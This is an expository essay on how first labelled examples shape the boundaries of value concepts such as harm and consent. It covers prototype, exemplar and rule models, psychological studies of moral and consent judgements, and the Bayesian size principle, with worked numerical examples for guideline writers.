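# How the first examples of a value concept shape where its boundaries later fall

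## How examples give a concept its centre and its boundary

People and machines learn many concepts from labelled examples. A teacher shows which of some cases belong to the concept, and the learner then sorts new, unlabelled cases. Psychologists call this category learning, and computer scientists call it classification. Most of the research concerns birds, furniture, dot patterns and cartoon animals, but people also teach value concepts this way. These are concepts people use to judge conduct, such as harm, consent or deception. What they cover is partly a normative choice, unlike what "bird" covers. A learner can therefore apply "harm" consistently and still leave out cases the teacher meant to include.

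The difficulty becomes practical when someone has to teach "harm" or "consent" to others who will apply it thousands of times. The pupils may be annotators, people whose job is to label texts or images. They may also be a classifier, which is a program that assigns labels, or a language model. A definition such as "conduct that seriously damages a person's interests" leaves a great deal open, so the teacher adds anchor examples, labelled cases chosen on purpose to teach the concept. The first labelled examples from which a learner starts form its seed set. First examples enter at four points:

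- the written guidelines for annotators, where a few worked cases usually follow the definition;
- the seed set of a classifier;
- the data for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples;
- the prompt, or input, of a language model, which can contain a few worked examples and leaves the model's weights (its learned numerical settings) unchanged.

A gap in the examples at one of these points can carry over to another. If the guidelines illustrate harm with three assaults, annotators may not label a fraud as harmful, and a classifier trained on their labels may then miss fraud too. Whether that happens depends on how the annotators and the classifier each generalize from the cases they have seen to new ones.

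### Typical members and doubtful ones

For a long time philosophers took a concept to be a definition, a set of features that every member has and no outsider shares. *Learning from Exemplars and Prototypes in Machine Learning and Psychology* (Zubek and Kuncheva, 2018) recounts how Ludwig Wittgenstein challenged this view with the category of games. Card games, ball games and ring-a-ring-a-roses resemble one another in overlapping ways, but have no obvious feature common to them all. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Wittgenstein also argued that when people use a category, they impose on it a definition that suits their goals. For a value concept such as "harm", an insurer and a school may reasonably draw the boundary in different places.

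In the 1970s psychologists began to measure how typical different members of a category are. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, had people list the attributes of items that others had already rated for typicality. The most typical members shared the most attributes with the rest of their category and the fewest with other categories. This is why a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. Exposure alone does not explain typicality. As the textbook chapter *Nature of Categories* points out, a person may see rugs and tables every day and still find the table far more typical of furniture. By the same reasoning, a punch would be a typical harm even for a learner who rarely encounters one, because it shares pain, injury and an unwilling victim with many other harms.

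Typicality also predicts where people agree. For *Natural categories* (1978), thirty students judged 540 pairs such as "apple, fruit" twice, in separate sessions. They agreed with each other and with their own earlier answers that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not. They disagreed about bookends, and many changed their minds between sessions. A chair is a central case of furniture, which nearly everyone who has the concept includes, while bookends are a boundary case, on which competent judges disagree or hesitate. Explaining how a learner who has met only chairs will come to treat bookends requires an account of learning, which the experiment does not provide.

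### Averages, remembered cases and rules

On the prototype account, the learner condenses the known members of a category into a prototype, a summary that is often their average, and assigns each new case to the category with the nearest prototype. The classic evidence comes from a 1968 study by Posner and Keele, who taught people to sort distorted versions of patterns without showing them the originals. According to their abstract, people later classified the unseen original more easily than other new patterns from the same category. Posner and Keele left open whether people had formed the prototype during learning or only when they first saw the original.

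Houser, Resnick and Zeithamova (2024), in *Successful generalization of conceptual knowledge after training to remember specific events*, set out the formulas that psychologists now fit to people's answers. Write x for the new case and P for the prototype of harm. The distance between them adds up their differences on each feature:

d(x, P) = w₁|x₁ − P₁| + w₂|x₂ − P₂| + …

Each weight w stands for the attention that the learner gives to a feature. Similarity then falls off exponentially with distance, and the probability of the answer "harm" is harm's share of the total similarity:

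S(x, harm) = exp(−c · d(x, P))

Probability of "harm" = S(x, harm) / [S(x, harm) + S(x, harmless)]

The sensitivity constant c sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. At c = 1, a case at distance 1 counts about 1,100 times as much as a case at distance 8.

An exemplar model drops the summary. The learner compares the new case with remembered individual examples and adds up the similarities:

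S(x, harm) = Σ exp(−c · d(x, y)), summed over every stored harm case y

This is the generalized context model, which Robert Nosofsky developed in the 1980s from the theory in Medin and Schaffer's *Context Theory of Classification Learning* (1978). Medin and Schaffer proposed that a new case acts as a cue that retrieves similar cases from memory, and that similarities on separate features multiply. A mannequin resembles a human being in many respects, but it is not alive, and that one large difference brings the product close to zero. Multiplication also gives one close match and one distant match more total weight than two middling ones. Let s, between 0 and 1, be the similarity that remains after a mismatch on one feature. A stored case with one mismatch and another with three then contribute a total of s + s³, while two cases with two mismatches each contribute a total of 2s². At s = 0.5,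 the totals are 0.625 and 0.5. *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* explains that Nosofsky's exponential keeps this property because the exponential of a sum of feature differences is a product of exponentials.

The formulas look alike because, as Zubek and Kuncheva observe, the two accounts technically differ only in how many points represent a category. Some models fall between the two. *Automatic Adaptation to Concept Complexity and Subjective Natural Concepts* (2025) describes one called SUSTAIN, which represents each category with a few clusters.

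In rule learning, by contrast, the learner looks for a condition that can be put into words and that decides membership, such as "harm if injury is above 5", and distance from the examples no longer matters. *Theories of Concept Representation* (Graham and Griffin, 2025) gives the example of a strike in baseball. Short rules are easier to learn than long ones. *Human-like Category Learning by Injecting Ecological Priors from Large Language Models* (Jagadish, Coda-Forno and colleagues, 2024) uses as a benchmark a classic experiment by Roger Shepard and colleagues, in which people sorted eight figures that varied in shape, size and colour. When one feature determined the category, errors fell to zero after four blocks of 16 trials. Under the hardest scheme, in which the category depended on all three features together, people still made errors about 10.6% of the time after fifteen blocks.

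### An invented example: injury and fraud

Suppose a teacher scores every case from 0 to 10 on two features, bodily injury and loss through deception, and means "harm" to cover serious instances of either. The harm seeds are three violent incidents, at (9, 1), (8, 0) and (10, 2). The harmless seeds are at (1, 1), (0, 2) and (2, 0). A new case at (1, 9) is a fraud in which someone lost their savings but was barely injured. The table gives each seed's straight-line distance from this fraud, weighting both features equally, and its similarity at c = 1. It also includes a fraud at (2, 8), which the teacher might have used as a seed instead of (10, 2).

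| Seed | Label | Distance from (1, 9) | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 1) | harm | 11.3 | 0.00001 |
| (8, 0) | harm | 11.4 | 0.00001 |
| (10, 2) | harm | 11.4 | 0.00001 |
| (2, 8), the substitute | harm | 1.4 | 0.243 |
| (1, 1) | harmless | 8.0 | 0.0003 |
| (0, 2) | harmless | 7.1 | 0.0008 |
| (2, 0) | harmless | 9.1 | 0.0001 |

The three violent seeds average (9, 1), and the harmless seeds average (1, 1). The fraud lies 11.3 from the harm prototype and 8 from the harmless one, so a prototype learner classifies it as harmless. Because the two averages have the same deception score, the boundary falls at an injury score of 5, and deception has no effect on the classification. The learner would therefore never count a fraud without injury as harm, however much the victim lost. An exemplar learner also misclassifies the fraud, giving "harm" a probability of about 0.03, because every stored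 harm is far away.

A rule learner could include or exclude the fraud, because several rules fit all six seeds. "Harm if injury is above 5" fits them and excludes the fraud. "Harm if injury or deception is above 5" and "harm if the two scores add up to more than 5" also fit them, but include it. The seeds alone don't favour any of these rules. A preference for short rules would favour the first, and so would the size principle, the Bayesian result that examples drawn from a concept favour the smallest concept that contains them all.

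If the fraud at (2, 8) replaces (10, 2), the harm prototype moves to (6.33, 3). The new case is then 8.03 from the harm prototype and 8.00 from the harmless one. The prototype learner still calls it harmless, but only narrowly, since the probability formula gives "harm" a 0.49 chance. The exemplar learner's probability of "harm" rises to about 0.99, because the stored fraud is only 1.4 away and outweighs all the other seeds together. The two learners' boundaries also end up far apart. Among cases with an injury score of 1, the exemplar learner starts to answer "harm" at a deception score between 5 and 6, and the prototype learner at just over 9.

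The rule learner has to give up "injury above 5" unless it allows exceptions. No other cut-off on injury alone can work, because the seeds (2, 8) and (2, 0) have the same injury score but opposite labels. The two broader rules still fit the seeds, and both classify the new fraud as a harm. If the learner instead keeps the old rule and treats the fraud seed as an exception, the new fraud counts as a harm only if the exception is interpreted broadly enough to include it.

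So the effect of a seed depends on the kind of learner. A learner that remembers individual cases needs only one well-placed example of fraud, while one that averages them needs more examples or a separate cluster for fraud. If the injuries and the fraud had separate clusters, the new case would again lie 1.4 from the nearest centre of harm.

The exemplar learner's judgement depends on two settings that the teacher does not control. The first is sensitivity. At c = 0.1, distant cases keep much of their weight, and the probability of "harm" drops from 0.99 to 0.53. The second is attention. If the learner attends only to injury, the stored fraud looks like another case with hardly any injury, and the probability falls to about 0.18. Medin and Schaffer saw how this could happen in people. Someone testing the idea that red cards go in one pile and green cards in the other may store little about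 the shapes on them. Likewise, an annotator who decides early that harm means injury may read a fraud example and retain almost nothing about the deception.

Remembering single cases also has a drawback, because an exemplar learner relies on a mislabelled seed as much as on a correct one. Engineers have methods for removing suspect cases, but these can do damage too. Zubek and Kuncheva describe an early one, published by Wilson in 1972, which deletes any example whose nearest neighbours have a different label. With one neighbour per case, this method deletes only the fraud example from the second seed set.

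### Which kind of learner people are

Psychologists have argued for almost fifty years over whether people represent a concept by a prototype, which averages its cases, or by exemplars, the individual cases themselves. Each side has a good objection to the other. A prototype leaves out exceptions and how much the cases vary. Watermelons vary in size much more than basketballs do, so a sphere halfway between their average sizes is probably a watermelon, but the two averages alone cannot show this. Rosch questioned the exemplar view because she doubted that people store every case they meet and consult them all. J. David Smith and John Paul Minda added that much of the support for exemplars came from a single artificial design, with nine training cases described by four yes-or-no features. Researchers had used it in more than thirty experiments, although people found it very hard to learn.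 Zubek and Kuncheva note that in one of them only 36 of 96 participants ever got through the nine cases without a mistake.

Which model fits best depends a good deal on how the category is laid out. Houser and colleagues used cartoon animals with eight features and no exceptions. They had 71 students memorise which background scene went with each of eight animals, without telling them that the animals formed two groups. On a later test, the prototype model fitted 58% of the students best and the exemplar model 20%. Most of the rest answered no better than chance. The students also sorted the two prototypes, which they had never seen, more accurately than the animals they had studied. Memory for individual animals still had some effect, since students did better on studied animals than on new ones equally far from the prototype. This is good evidence that people can average examples without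 being told to, but weaker evidence about a concept like harm, which may have no single centre.

Experiments with exceptions more closely resemble the fraud problem. In Smith and Minda's design, each category has a prototype, several near copies of it, and one member that looks almost exactly like the other category's prototype. People get these exceptions wrong at first and learn them later. *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (2026) reproduces this pattern in a simulation, and Jagadish and colleagues found that both people and a neural network they had trained on realistic sorting tasks came to rely more on exemplars. Many researchers have interpreted this as a switch in method from prototypes to exemplars.

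Hutchinson, Little and Osth (2026) dispute that reading in *Recency is sufficient for reconciling categorisation and memory*. They reanalysed an experiment by Devraj and colleagues in which people sorted 14 nonsense words into two categories. Apart from one exception in each category, the words in one were variations on "gafuzi" and those in the other were variations on "livamo". When every word appeared at a steady rate throughout, the exemplar model's advantage over the prototype model grew over time. When each word appeared often at first and then less and less, the advantage shrank, and Devraj and colleagues concluded that people had fallen back on prototypes as their memories of single words faded. Hutchinson and colleagues traced nearly all of the difference to the exceptions. A prototype model cannot correctly predict the categories of both an exception and the ordinary members, so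 its fit looks better whenever people fail on exceptions, whatever the reason. An exemplar model in which memories fade with time produced both patterns with one set of parameters. A mixture of prototypes and exemplars fitted about equally well. Hutchinson and colleagues prefer their own account because it is simpler, but they accept that the data cannot rule out the mixture.

Both theories have much the same practical implication for someone teaching a value concept. A single example of fraud among examples of injury is an exception, and people tend to get exceptions wrong until they have seen them many times, and again once they have begun to forget them. In the evenly spaced version of the word experiment, each word appeared 44 times, with feedback, whereas an annotator may read a guideline example only once.

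People may well learn categories in more than one way. Bowman et al., in *Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning*, scanned people as they learned and found separate sets of brain regions that tracked the prototype model and the exemplar model. *Comparing Exemplar- and Rule-Based Theories of Categorization* reports that people rely on rules when the items are easy to confuse and on exemplars when the items are distinct, and suggests that people start with rules. If so, the earliest examples of harm may shape the concept mainly by suggesting a rule, and the order of the examples would matter.

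In computer models, the choice between prototypes and exemplars is partly a question of efficiency. *Analyzing the Benefits of Prototypes for Semi-Supervised Category Learning* (Zhang, Nelson and Griffiths, 2024) treats both as ways to estimate how likely a category is to produce a given case. A prototype model assumes a simple shape, such as a bell curve around an average, while an exemplar model derives the shape from the stored cases. Zhang and colleagues expect prototypes to help most where the boundaries between categories are simple. The boundaries of a concept that covers assault, fraud and neglect are unlikely to be simple.

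Language models are harder still to classify as averaging or remembering learners. An earlier study of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, found that it learned what a class of verbs has in common about 50 training steps before it learned what sets each verb apart. This looked like abstraction first and details later. In *Exemplars in Disguise*, Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026) applied the same test to simulated learners that only memorise and cannot represent a class. In one version, 85% of the runs showed the same supposed sign of abstraction. Houghton and Kapatsinski also doubt that the distinction between abstracting and memorising is well defined for a system that stores everything in one shared set of weights. To find out whether a given model will treat a fraud seed as the averaging learner does or as the remembering one does, someone still has to test it on unseen frauds.

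In *What Makes a Good Example?* (2026), people picked examples to represent a category whose members ranged along a scale from 0 to 100. They chose the exact midpoint most often, on 26.4% of trials, followed by the two end points at 12.5% each. People who could give three examples spread them much more widely than chance would, but when only one was allowed, they tended to choose the middle.

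## Choosing the central cases of harm and consent

Harm and consent have no numerical scale with an obvious midpoint, so a teacher who wants a central example has to guess which cases are central, and will probably choose the first one that comes to mind. Annotators already have their own idea of what harm or consent looks like, and they rely on it wherever the teacher's examples don't help.

Jurors may also have to decide for themselves what consent means. At Bill Cosby's second trial for sexual assault, the jury asked for the legal definition of consent. The judge would not add to the definition of the crime and told the jurors that they would decide what consent meant to them. Sommers notes in *Commonsense Consent* (2020) that the criminal codes of 21 American states do not define the word.

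A teacher needs to know which cases the people who will apply a concept already treat as central, because they will understand those cases without much explanation. The teacher can then also identify other cases that belong to the concept but that these people are unlikely to think of unless someone points them out.

### An agent, a victim and some damage

In their theory of dyadic morality, the psychologists Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray argue that people judge conduct against a template for the central case of harm, in which an intentional agent causes damage to a vulnerable victim. People who hear that a man intentionally "gished" a little girl, who then cried, assume that he did something wrong, even though "gished" is a made-up verb.

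Acts fit the template to different degrees. An act seems more harmful, and more immoral, the more obvious the agent's intention, the victim's suffering and the causal link between the two. A chief executive who slaps a two-year-old fits the template almost perfectly, while a one-year-old who squashes an ant barely fits it. Schein and Gray are describing perceived harm, so two people can share the template and still disagree about whether pornography harms anyone.

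Several experiments support the theory. When Schein and Gray asked people for an example of something morally wrong, more than 90% named a harm such as murder or abuse. In a speeded task, people took about 600 milliseconds to classify murder and rape as harmful, 800 for lying and 850 for gossip, and their judgements of immorality followed a similar gradient. Another experiment used supposedly victimless acts, such as rubbing faeces on a Bible. People saw more harm in these acts when they had to answer quickly than when they had time to think. This result is hard to explain if people only invent the harm afterwards to justify their judgement.

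The 90% figure matters most for choosing anchors, because asking people for an example of a wrong is much like asking them for a seed set. A guideline author working from memory will probably name murder and abuse too.

Pizarro and Tannenbaum (2012), in *Mindless, Harmless, and Blameworthy*, objected to an earlier version of the theory. They found its simplicity attractive but pointed out that people sometimes assign blame when harm or agency seems to be missing. Defenders reply that people also respond to harm that might have happened, as when a drunk driver gets home safely but could have killed someone. But if possible harm counts, observers can find some in almost any act they dislike, and an annotator can no longer use the template to decide where to stop counting acts as harmful.

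In *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2021) doubt that there is a fixed template. On their account, people learn to apply the label "wrong" through practice, much as a frequent traveller learns what belongs in a suitcase. Each use strengthens the habit, and the situation determines which features come to mind. Their example is a professor who regards plagiarism as a typical wrong while marking essays but hardly cares about it when worrying about colleagues' insecure contracts.

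McHugh and colleagues' evidence against dyadic morality comes partly from a story about consensual incest, which they gave to 723 people over three studies. If the theory is right, people should see harm in the act if they call it wrong, and no harm if they don't. When people were offered statements about harm to endorse, 17% of the answers broke this pattern. When people were counted as seeing harm only if they mentioned it in their own words, 55% did. The second figure probably exaggerates the problem, since people often leave out reasons they would accept if asked. Separately, only half of 613 people thought it wrong for two people to take part in an activity that might injure either of them. This is weak evidence against Schein and Gray, because two willing boxers are not clearly an agent and a victim. But it does give a teacher reason to expect that examples of harm taken from sport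 will divide annotators.

The two accounts also differ over what makes a wrong typical. In Schein and Gray's template, the most typical wrongs are largely the most severe ones, since murder is both the gravest wrong and the clearest. McHugh and colleagues predict that, among equally severe acts, the most typical will be those that people meet often and label consistently. They have not yet tested this, and the examples of rugs and tables in the previous section suggest that frequency alone does not make something typical. Whichever account is right, a teacher who asks for "clear" cases of harm is likely to receive grave ones, and a learner who sees only those may conclude that a minor theft harms nobody.

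### Harms at the edge of the template

The agent-and-victim template describes what people tend to produce when someone asks them for an example. Taking each of its parts away in turn gives four kinds of harm that a seed set built on it would leave at the edge:

- Negligence lacks the intention. A parent who forgets a child in a hot car did not mean to hurt anyone.
- Diffuse harm lacks a victim whom anyone can point to. A factory may slightly raise the risk of illness for thousands of people.
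- Omission weakens the causal link. People think it worse to poison a rival by recommending a salad with peanuts in it than to keep quiet while the rival orders one.
- Harm to oneself has only one person in it, who is both agent and victim.

Any of these may become an omitted subgroup, a kind of case that belongs to the concept but is absent from the seed set. Cases that lack several parts at once are even further from the central cases. The table describes four invented cases by four yes-or-no features.

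| Case | Serious damage | Intended | Identifiable person affected | Active step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Unanswered invitation | no | no | yes | no |
| Leaking chemical tank that nobody repaired | yes | no | no | no |
| Carer forgets a patient's insulin | yes | no | yes | no |

Suppose an exemplar learner starts with the assault as its only harm seed and the unanswered invitation as its only harmless one, and each mismatched feature halves the similarity between two cases. The leaking tank differs from the assault on three features, for a similarity of 0.125, and from the invitation on two, for a similarity of 0.25. The learner therefore gives "harm" a probability of one in three, even though the leak may have poisoned a town. If the teacher adds the forgotten insulin as a second harm seed, which differs from the leak on only one feature, the probability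 rises to 0.71. A learner that gave damage more weight than the other features would do better from the start, but it can't learn that weighting from one assault.

The teacher may not want the concept to include all four kinds. Many people would leave out risks that an adult knowingly accepts. But the teacher should make that choice deliberately, and a seed set made only of assaults can determine which kinds are included before anyone notices there is a choice.

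### When people find consent despite a lie

Philosophers and lawyers usually hold that valid consent must be free, competent and informed, so coercion, incapacity and deception can each defeat it. Someone who is wrong about what a proposal involves cannot tell whether it fits their wishes. Courts have long reasoned this way. In 1888 a New York court upheld the kidnapping conviction of John De Leon, who had lured a young woman onto a ship to Panama by falsely promising her a job as a governess. She had boarded willingly, but the court held that the lie cancelled her consent.

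Sommers tested whether ordinary Americans share this view. In a typical story, Ellen refuses to sleep with married men. Frank is married but tells her he is single, and she agrees to sleep with him. Respondents then rated how far she had consented, from 0 to 100. Other stories had the same structure but concerned surgery, police searches, research and house sales. The table gives average ratings from several of the studies, most of which had about 50 to 100 people per story.

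| What happened | Average consent rating |
|---|---|
| Police lied about what they were looking for, and a man let them search his home | 82 |
| A man lied about being married | 77 |
| A seller lied about termites in a house | 73 |
| A surgeon lied about insurance cover for an ankle operation | 67 |
| A man lied about having HIV and infected his partner | 49 |
| A man threatened to reveal a woman's secret unless she slept with him | 31 |
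| A man pretended to be his twin brother, the woman's boyfriend | 26 |
| A surgeon operated on a patient's bunion after she had refused | 8 |

Respondents treated the lie and the consent as separate matters. They thought the liars had behaved badly, rating Frank's behaviour 85 out of 100 for wrongness and his likeability at 13. Their judgements of consent also depended on more than whether someone had said yes, because the woman who gave in to the threat said yes too. In a pilot test, people had judged that threat and a lie about marriage to be about equally wrong.

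The bunion story does not fit well with the general claim that most people think consent obtained by fraud is still consent. In a second version of the story, the surgeon falsely told the patient that her insurance would pay, and she agreed. The consent rating rose from 8 to 42, and respondents thought the surgeon deserved less punishment for operating, so they gave some moral weight even to agreement based on a lie. But 42 is below the midpoint, and 60% of the respondents who read this version said that as jurors they would call the operation a battery.

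There are two possible explanations for why impersonating a woman's boyfriend defeats her consent when lying about having a wife does not. The boyfriend's identity might matter more to her, or it might be part of what the act is. To separate these explanations, Sommers gave 604 people stories for which they predict opposite judgements. In one, Brett volunteers for a demonstration examination because he wants to help medical students learn. The professor either lies about whether the students will learn anything, which matters a great deal to Brett, or promises to examine his abdomen and examines his ears instead, which matters less to him. Respondents found less consent when the lie concerned the body part, and stories about a tattoo and a purchase gave the same result. Ordinary judgements of consent apparently depend on a shared idea of which features are essential to an act, regardless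 of what the person involved cares about.

That explanation could become circular if "essential" just means whatever people think defeats consent. In *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation*, Sommers (2023) therefore looked for an independent measure in two wording tests that cognitive scientists use to study how people represent actions, the "by" test and the "basically doing" test. Only the "by" test predicted people's judgements of consent. Telling annotators to ask what someone was "basically doing" would therefore be a poor way to capture ordinary usage.

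### When a thoughtless yes counts

Deception leaves a person able to decide but gives them false information. In *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent*, Demaree-Cotton and Sommers (2022) focused instead on the decision-maker, asking whether valid consent requires someone to actually make a reasoned choice of their own or only to be capable of making one. Many philosophers and bioethicists think the decision itself must be rational, informed or true to the person's values.

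In the first experiment, 364 people read about someone who said yes to surgery, sex or a police search. The character either weighed the options carefully, could have weighed them but said yes without thinking, or was incapable of weighing them. On a seven-point scale, the average consent ratings were 6.0 for the careful yes, 6.4 for the unthinking yes and 4.8 for the yes from someone incapable of weighing the options. Respondents rated the unthinking yes as less likely than the careful one to be the right choice, but they still counted it as consent.

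A second experiment, with 384 people, specified the failings as impulse, peer pressure, ignorance and superstition. Participants were also told that the operation was wrong for the thoughtless patient. The ratings were 6.2, 5.9 and 5.2, in the same order. The difference between the ratings for the careful and the thoughtless patient was not statistically significant, but the evidence for no difference was weak.

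In the third experiment, by contrast, thoughtless consent did count for less than careful consent. Jessica, who is in hospital, lets Sam sell her precious diamond bracelet, and a stranger buys it. Consent ratings were 5.8 when Jessica thought carefully, 4.8 when she did not think at all and 2.8 when strong medication had clouded her mind. Across the same three conditions, the share of respondents who said that the buyer now owned the bracelet fell from 81% to 57% to 21%. One possible reason thoughtless consent counted for less is that respondents also rated the thoughtless Jessica as less capable than the careful one, so the story may not have cleanly separated thoughtlessness from reduced capability. The analysis covered 153 people and excluded about half of the recruits, most of them for failing comprehension checks.

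Across the three experiments, capacity clearly matters to ordinary people's judgments of consent, but it is less certain that exercising it makes no difference. The case of Jessica, who was heavily medicated, is a better anchor for incapacity than the cases in the first two experiments, because annotators are more likely to recognise it as one of missing consent. She scored well below the scale's midpoint of 4, whereas the incapable characters in those experiments still scored above it.

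### Ordinary usage, the law or an ideal

Philosophers see a lie about something a person has called a deal-breaker as a clear case of missing consent, while the public sees it as a boundary case at best. Sommers estimates that between an eighth and a half of her respondents rejected the majority view that the person had still consented. A teacher who takes central examples from philosophers will therefore draw a different boundary from one who takes them from the public, so someone has to decide whose concept the examples should teach.

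The argument for ordinary usage is partly democratic. The legal theorists Paul Robinson and Joshua Kleinfeld believe that criminal law should reflect the sense of justice of the people who live under it, and that people are more willing to obey rules they find fair. Robinson doesn't require agreement on every verdict, only broad agreement on which cases are worse. Respondents in the consent studies came close to such agreement, generally ranking threats and impersonation as more damaging to consent than a lie about marriage. Ordinary usage also makes annotators' work easier and lets people foresee how their conduct will be judged. Sommers nevertheless rejects ordinary usage as a standard, because shared moral intuitions can be short-sighted or cruel.

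A teacher who uses the law's concept instead can draw on decisions that courts have had to explain in public and that legislatures can change. A company or school writing its own guideline has no comparable authority. But lawyers use more than one concept of consent. Someone deceived into signing a contract can generally cancel it, while only seven American states treat every kind of fraud as invalidating consent to sex. In most states, obtaining sex by threatening to reveal a secret is not rape, although lay respondents saw little consent in it. Statutes may also be narrow for reasons unrelated to the concept, such as the difficulty of proving a lie, and even a clear statute has doubtful cases at its edges.

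The third option is to begin with what consent is for. If its purpose is to let people decide for themselves what happens to their bodies and property, their own priorities have to count. A Jehovah's Witness, for example, may refuse a blood transfusion that nearly everyone else would accept. By that standard, ordinary judgement is wrong about Brett's case, because it gives more weight to the body part than to the purpose he cared about. But somebody must choose the ideal, and philosophers disagree about which lies defeat consent. Sommers adds that the answer may differ between police searches, advertising, medical research and sexual assault, and that no survey can provide it.

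Where a guideline is meant to protect people from having their wishes overridden, it seems best to aim for the ideal of consent, because ordinary usage can count agreement obtained by a lie as consent. The surveys are still useful for predicting where annotators will go wrong. Arizona's sexual assault law, for instance, covers victims deceived about "the nature of the act". Sommers warns that such wording would probably fail to cover the man who lied about HIV, because many respondents thought that the act was sex and that his partner had agreed to it. Iowa's law on false imprisonment leaves less to intuition because it names force, threat and deception. Similarly, a teacher who wants lies to defeat consent should include some lies among the first examples, since annotators are unlikely to infer the point from threats and drunkenness.

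### A procedure for finding the centre

The following steps can be carried out with a few dozen cases and several groups of judges.

1. List kinds of case before writing individual ones. For harm, start with an assault and remove the intention, the identifiable victim, the active step and the second person, one at a time and then in combination. For consent, include threats, intoxication, lasting incapacity, thoughtless agreement, and lies about the act, the person, the cost and the purpose.

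2. Ask whether each case belongs to the concept. Separately, and preferably with different judges, ask how good an example it is. A typicality rating alone would make a penguin look like a doubtful bird. Collect a third rating for severity, so that a minor but clear harm does not drop out of the list.

3. Put the questions in the setting where people will use the concept. If moderators will apply it to messages, show them messages. Ask about consequences as well, as the bracelet experiment did with ownership, to check that "consent" means more to the judges than the word "yes".

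4. Look at the spread of the answers as well as the average. The HIV story averaged 49 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 42. If half the respondents had answered 0 and the other half 100, the standard deviation would have been 50. Many people were evidently quite sure of their answer, and they disagreed with one another.

5. Compare groups, and mark every kind of case on which they differ. Age, sex and similar traits did not consistently predict judgements in Sommers's studies, so it makes sense to begin with lawyers, annotators and the people whom the decisions will affect. Cases that all groups include and rate as typical can serve as central anchors. Those that all groups include but rate as untypical need anchors of their own, because few people will think of them unprompted. Where the groups disagree, whoever is responsible for the concept should choose a label and record the reason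 before any annotator sees the case as an example.

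## Deciding how many examples to show and how varied they should be

Three similar examples of consent can teach a narrower concept than one example would. A teacher who has collected central cases runs this risk, because they will probably want to show several of the clearest ones, and those may resemble one another. Probability theory explains the narrowing, and psychologists have tested the explanation, mostly with made-up words for dogs and peppers.

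### How similar examples narrow a concept

Suppose a new annotator reads the word "consent" in a hospital's guideline and considers three possible meanings. The narrowest counts only signed forms and covers 10 kinds of case. The middle meaning adds spoken agreement and gestures such as a nod, and covers 40 kinds. The widest also includes patients who simply go along with a procedure, and covers 100. Before seeing any examples, the annotator gives these meanings probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3.

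Bayes' rule tells the annotator how to revise these numbers. Multiply each one by the probability of seeing the examples if that meaning were correct, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. If an example is a random draw from the concept, a meaning h that covers |h| kinds of case gives each kind a probability of 1/|h|. For n independent draws the probability is 1/|h|ⁿ, and so

P(h | examples) ∝ P(h) / |h|ⁿ

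for every meaning that contains all n examples. A meaning that leaves out any of them gets zero. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, call this preference for smaller meanings the size principle.

After one signed form, the three products are 0.2/10 = 0.02, 0.5/40 = 0.0125 and 0.3/100 = 0.003. They add up to 0.0355, and dividing each product by that total gives the second row of the table. The last column shows the probability that a nod counts as consent, which is the sum of the probabilities of the two meanings that include it.

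| Examples so far | Signed forms only | Any explicit agreement | Going along as well | A nod counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| One signed form | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| Three signed forms | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.001 | 0.04 |
| Two signed forms and a spoken yes | 0 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 1.00 |

Three signed forms fit all three meanings, just as one does, but it would be an odd coincidence for every example to be a form if spoken agreement also counted. Each additional form multiplies the odds of the narrowest meaning against the middle one by 40/10, or 4, so the odds are 1.6 to 1 after one form and 25.6 to 1 after three. Replacing one form with a spoken yes rules out the narrowest meaning but doesn't make the annotator much more willing to count patients who merely go along, because the size principle still favours the middle meaning over the widest.

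A firm prior belief slows the narrowing but may not stop it. Suppose the annotator starts out almost sure that consent needn't be in writing, and gives the three meanings probabilities of 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30. One signed form raises the probability of the narrowest meaning only to 0.09, but three raise it to 0.65.

The learner still needs some prior beliefs about which meanings are plausible. Xu and Tenenbaum point out that if every possible set of cases were equally plausible, the best meaning would always be the one containing only the examples, so the learner would never generalize.

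An exemplar learner has the opposite tendency. It adds up similarities to remembered cases, so each extra signed form makes a nod slightly more likely to count, as long as the learner's settings stay fixed.

### When the examples are not a random sample

The size principle applies only if the annotator assumes that the examples were drawn at random from the concept. A teacher chooses anchor examples, so they are never random. One might choose signed forms because they are easy to reproduce in a guideline, whatever "consent" is meant to cover. Three forms would then be equally likely under all three meanings, and an annotator who knew this should keep the starting probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. A spoken yes would still rule out the narrowest meaning, leaving the other two at about 0.63 and 0.38.

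People seem to notice how examples were chosen. Xu and Tenenbaum describe a companion experiment with made-up objects, in which an experimenter pointed to three similar ones and called each a "fep". In another condition, the experimenter named only one fep and asked the learner to find two more, with a sticker for children who got both right. Learners picked objects much like the one they had seen, so they ended up with nearly the same three examples. Both children and adults then applied the word more broadly than when the experimenter had chosen all three. A learner's own cautious guesses give no information about how far the word extends. In the consent example, if the annotator picked two more forms this way, the probabilities would stay where the teacher's one form had put them, at 0.56, 0.35 and 0.08.

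A guideline author can state how the examples were chosen. A sentence such as "These are three easy cases, and many others count" gives an annotator a reason not to treat what the examples share as a boundary. This is weaker than adding a spoken yes to the examples, because the annotator has to remember the sentence and apply it, whereas the spoken yes is itself a case of the wider concept.

### Testing the principle with made-up words

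In Xu and Tenenbaum's main experiment with adults, 22 students saw one or three pictures labelled with a new word, such as "fep" for a Dalmatian, and then picked out the other feps from 24 pictures. They chose 76% of the items of the same everyday kind, such as other breeds of dog, after a single example, but only 16% after three nearly identical examples.

The range of the examples mattered too. When people saw three examples of one everyday kind, such as three breeds of dog, they included 91% of the other items of that kind but only 4% of the wider class, such as other animals. When the examples were as varied as a Dalmatian, a toucan and a pig, people accepted 87% of the wider class. They generally chose the smallest familiar category that included every example.

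Three- and four-year-olds behaved similarly. In one experiment with 36 children, the experimenter either named a single toy three times or named three similar toys once each. The children extended the word to 40% of the other items of the same everyday kind when one toy was named, and to 6% when three were. They heard the label three times in both conditions, so the narrowing came from having three separate examples.

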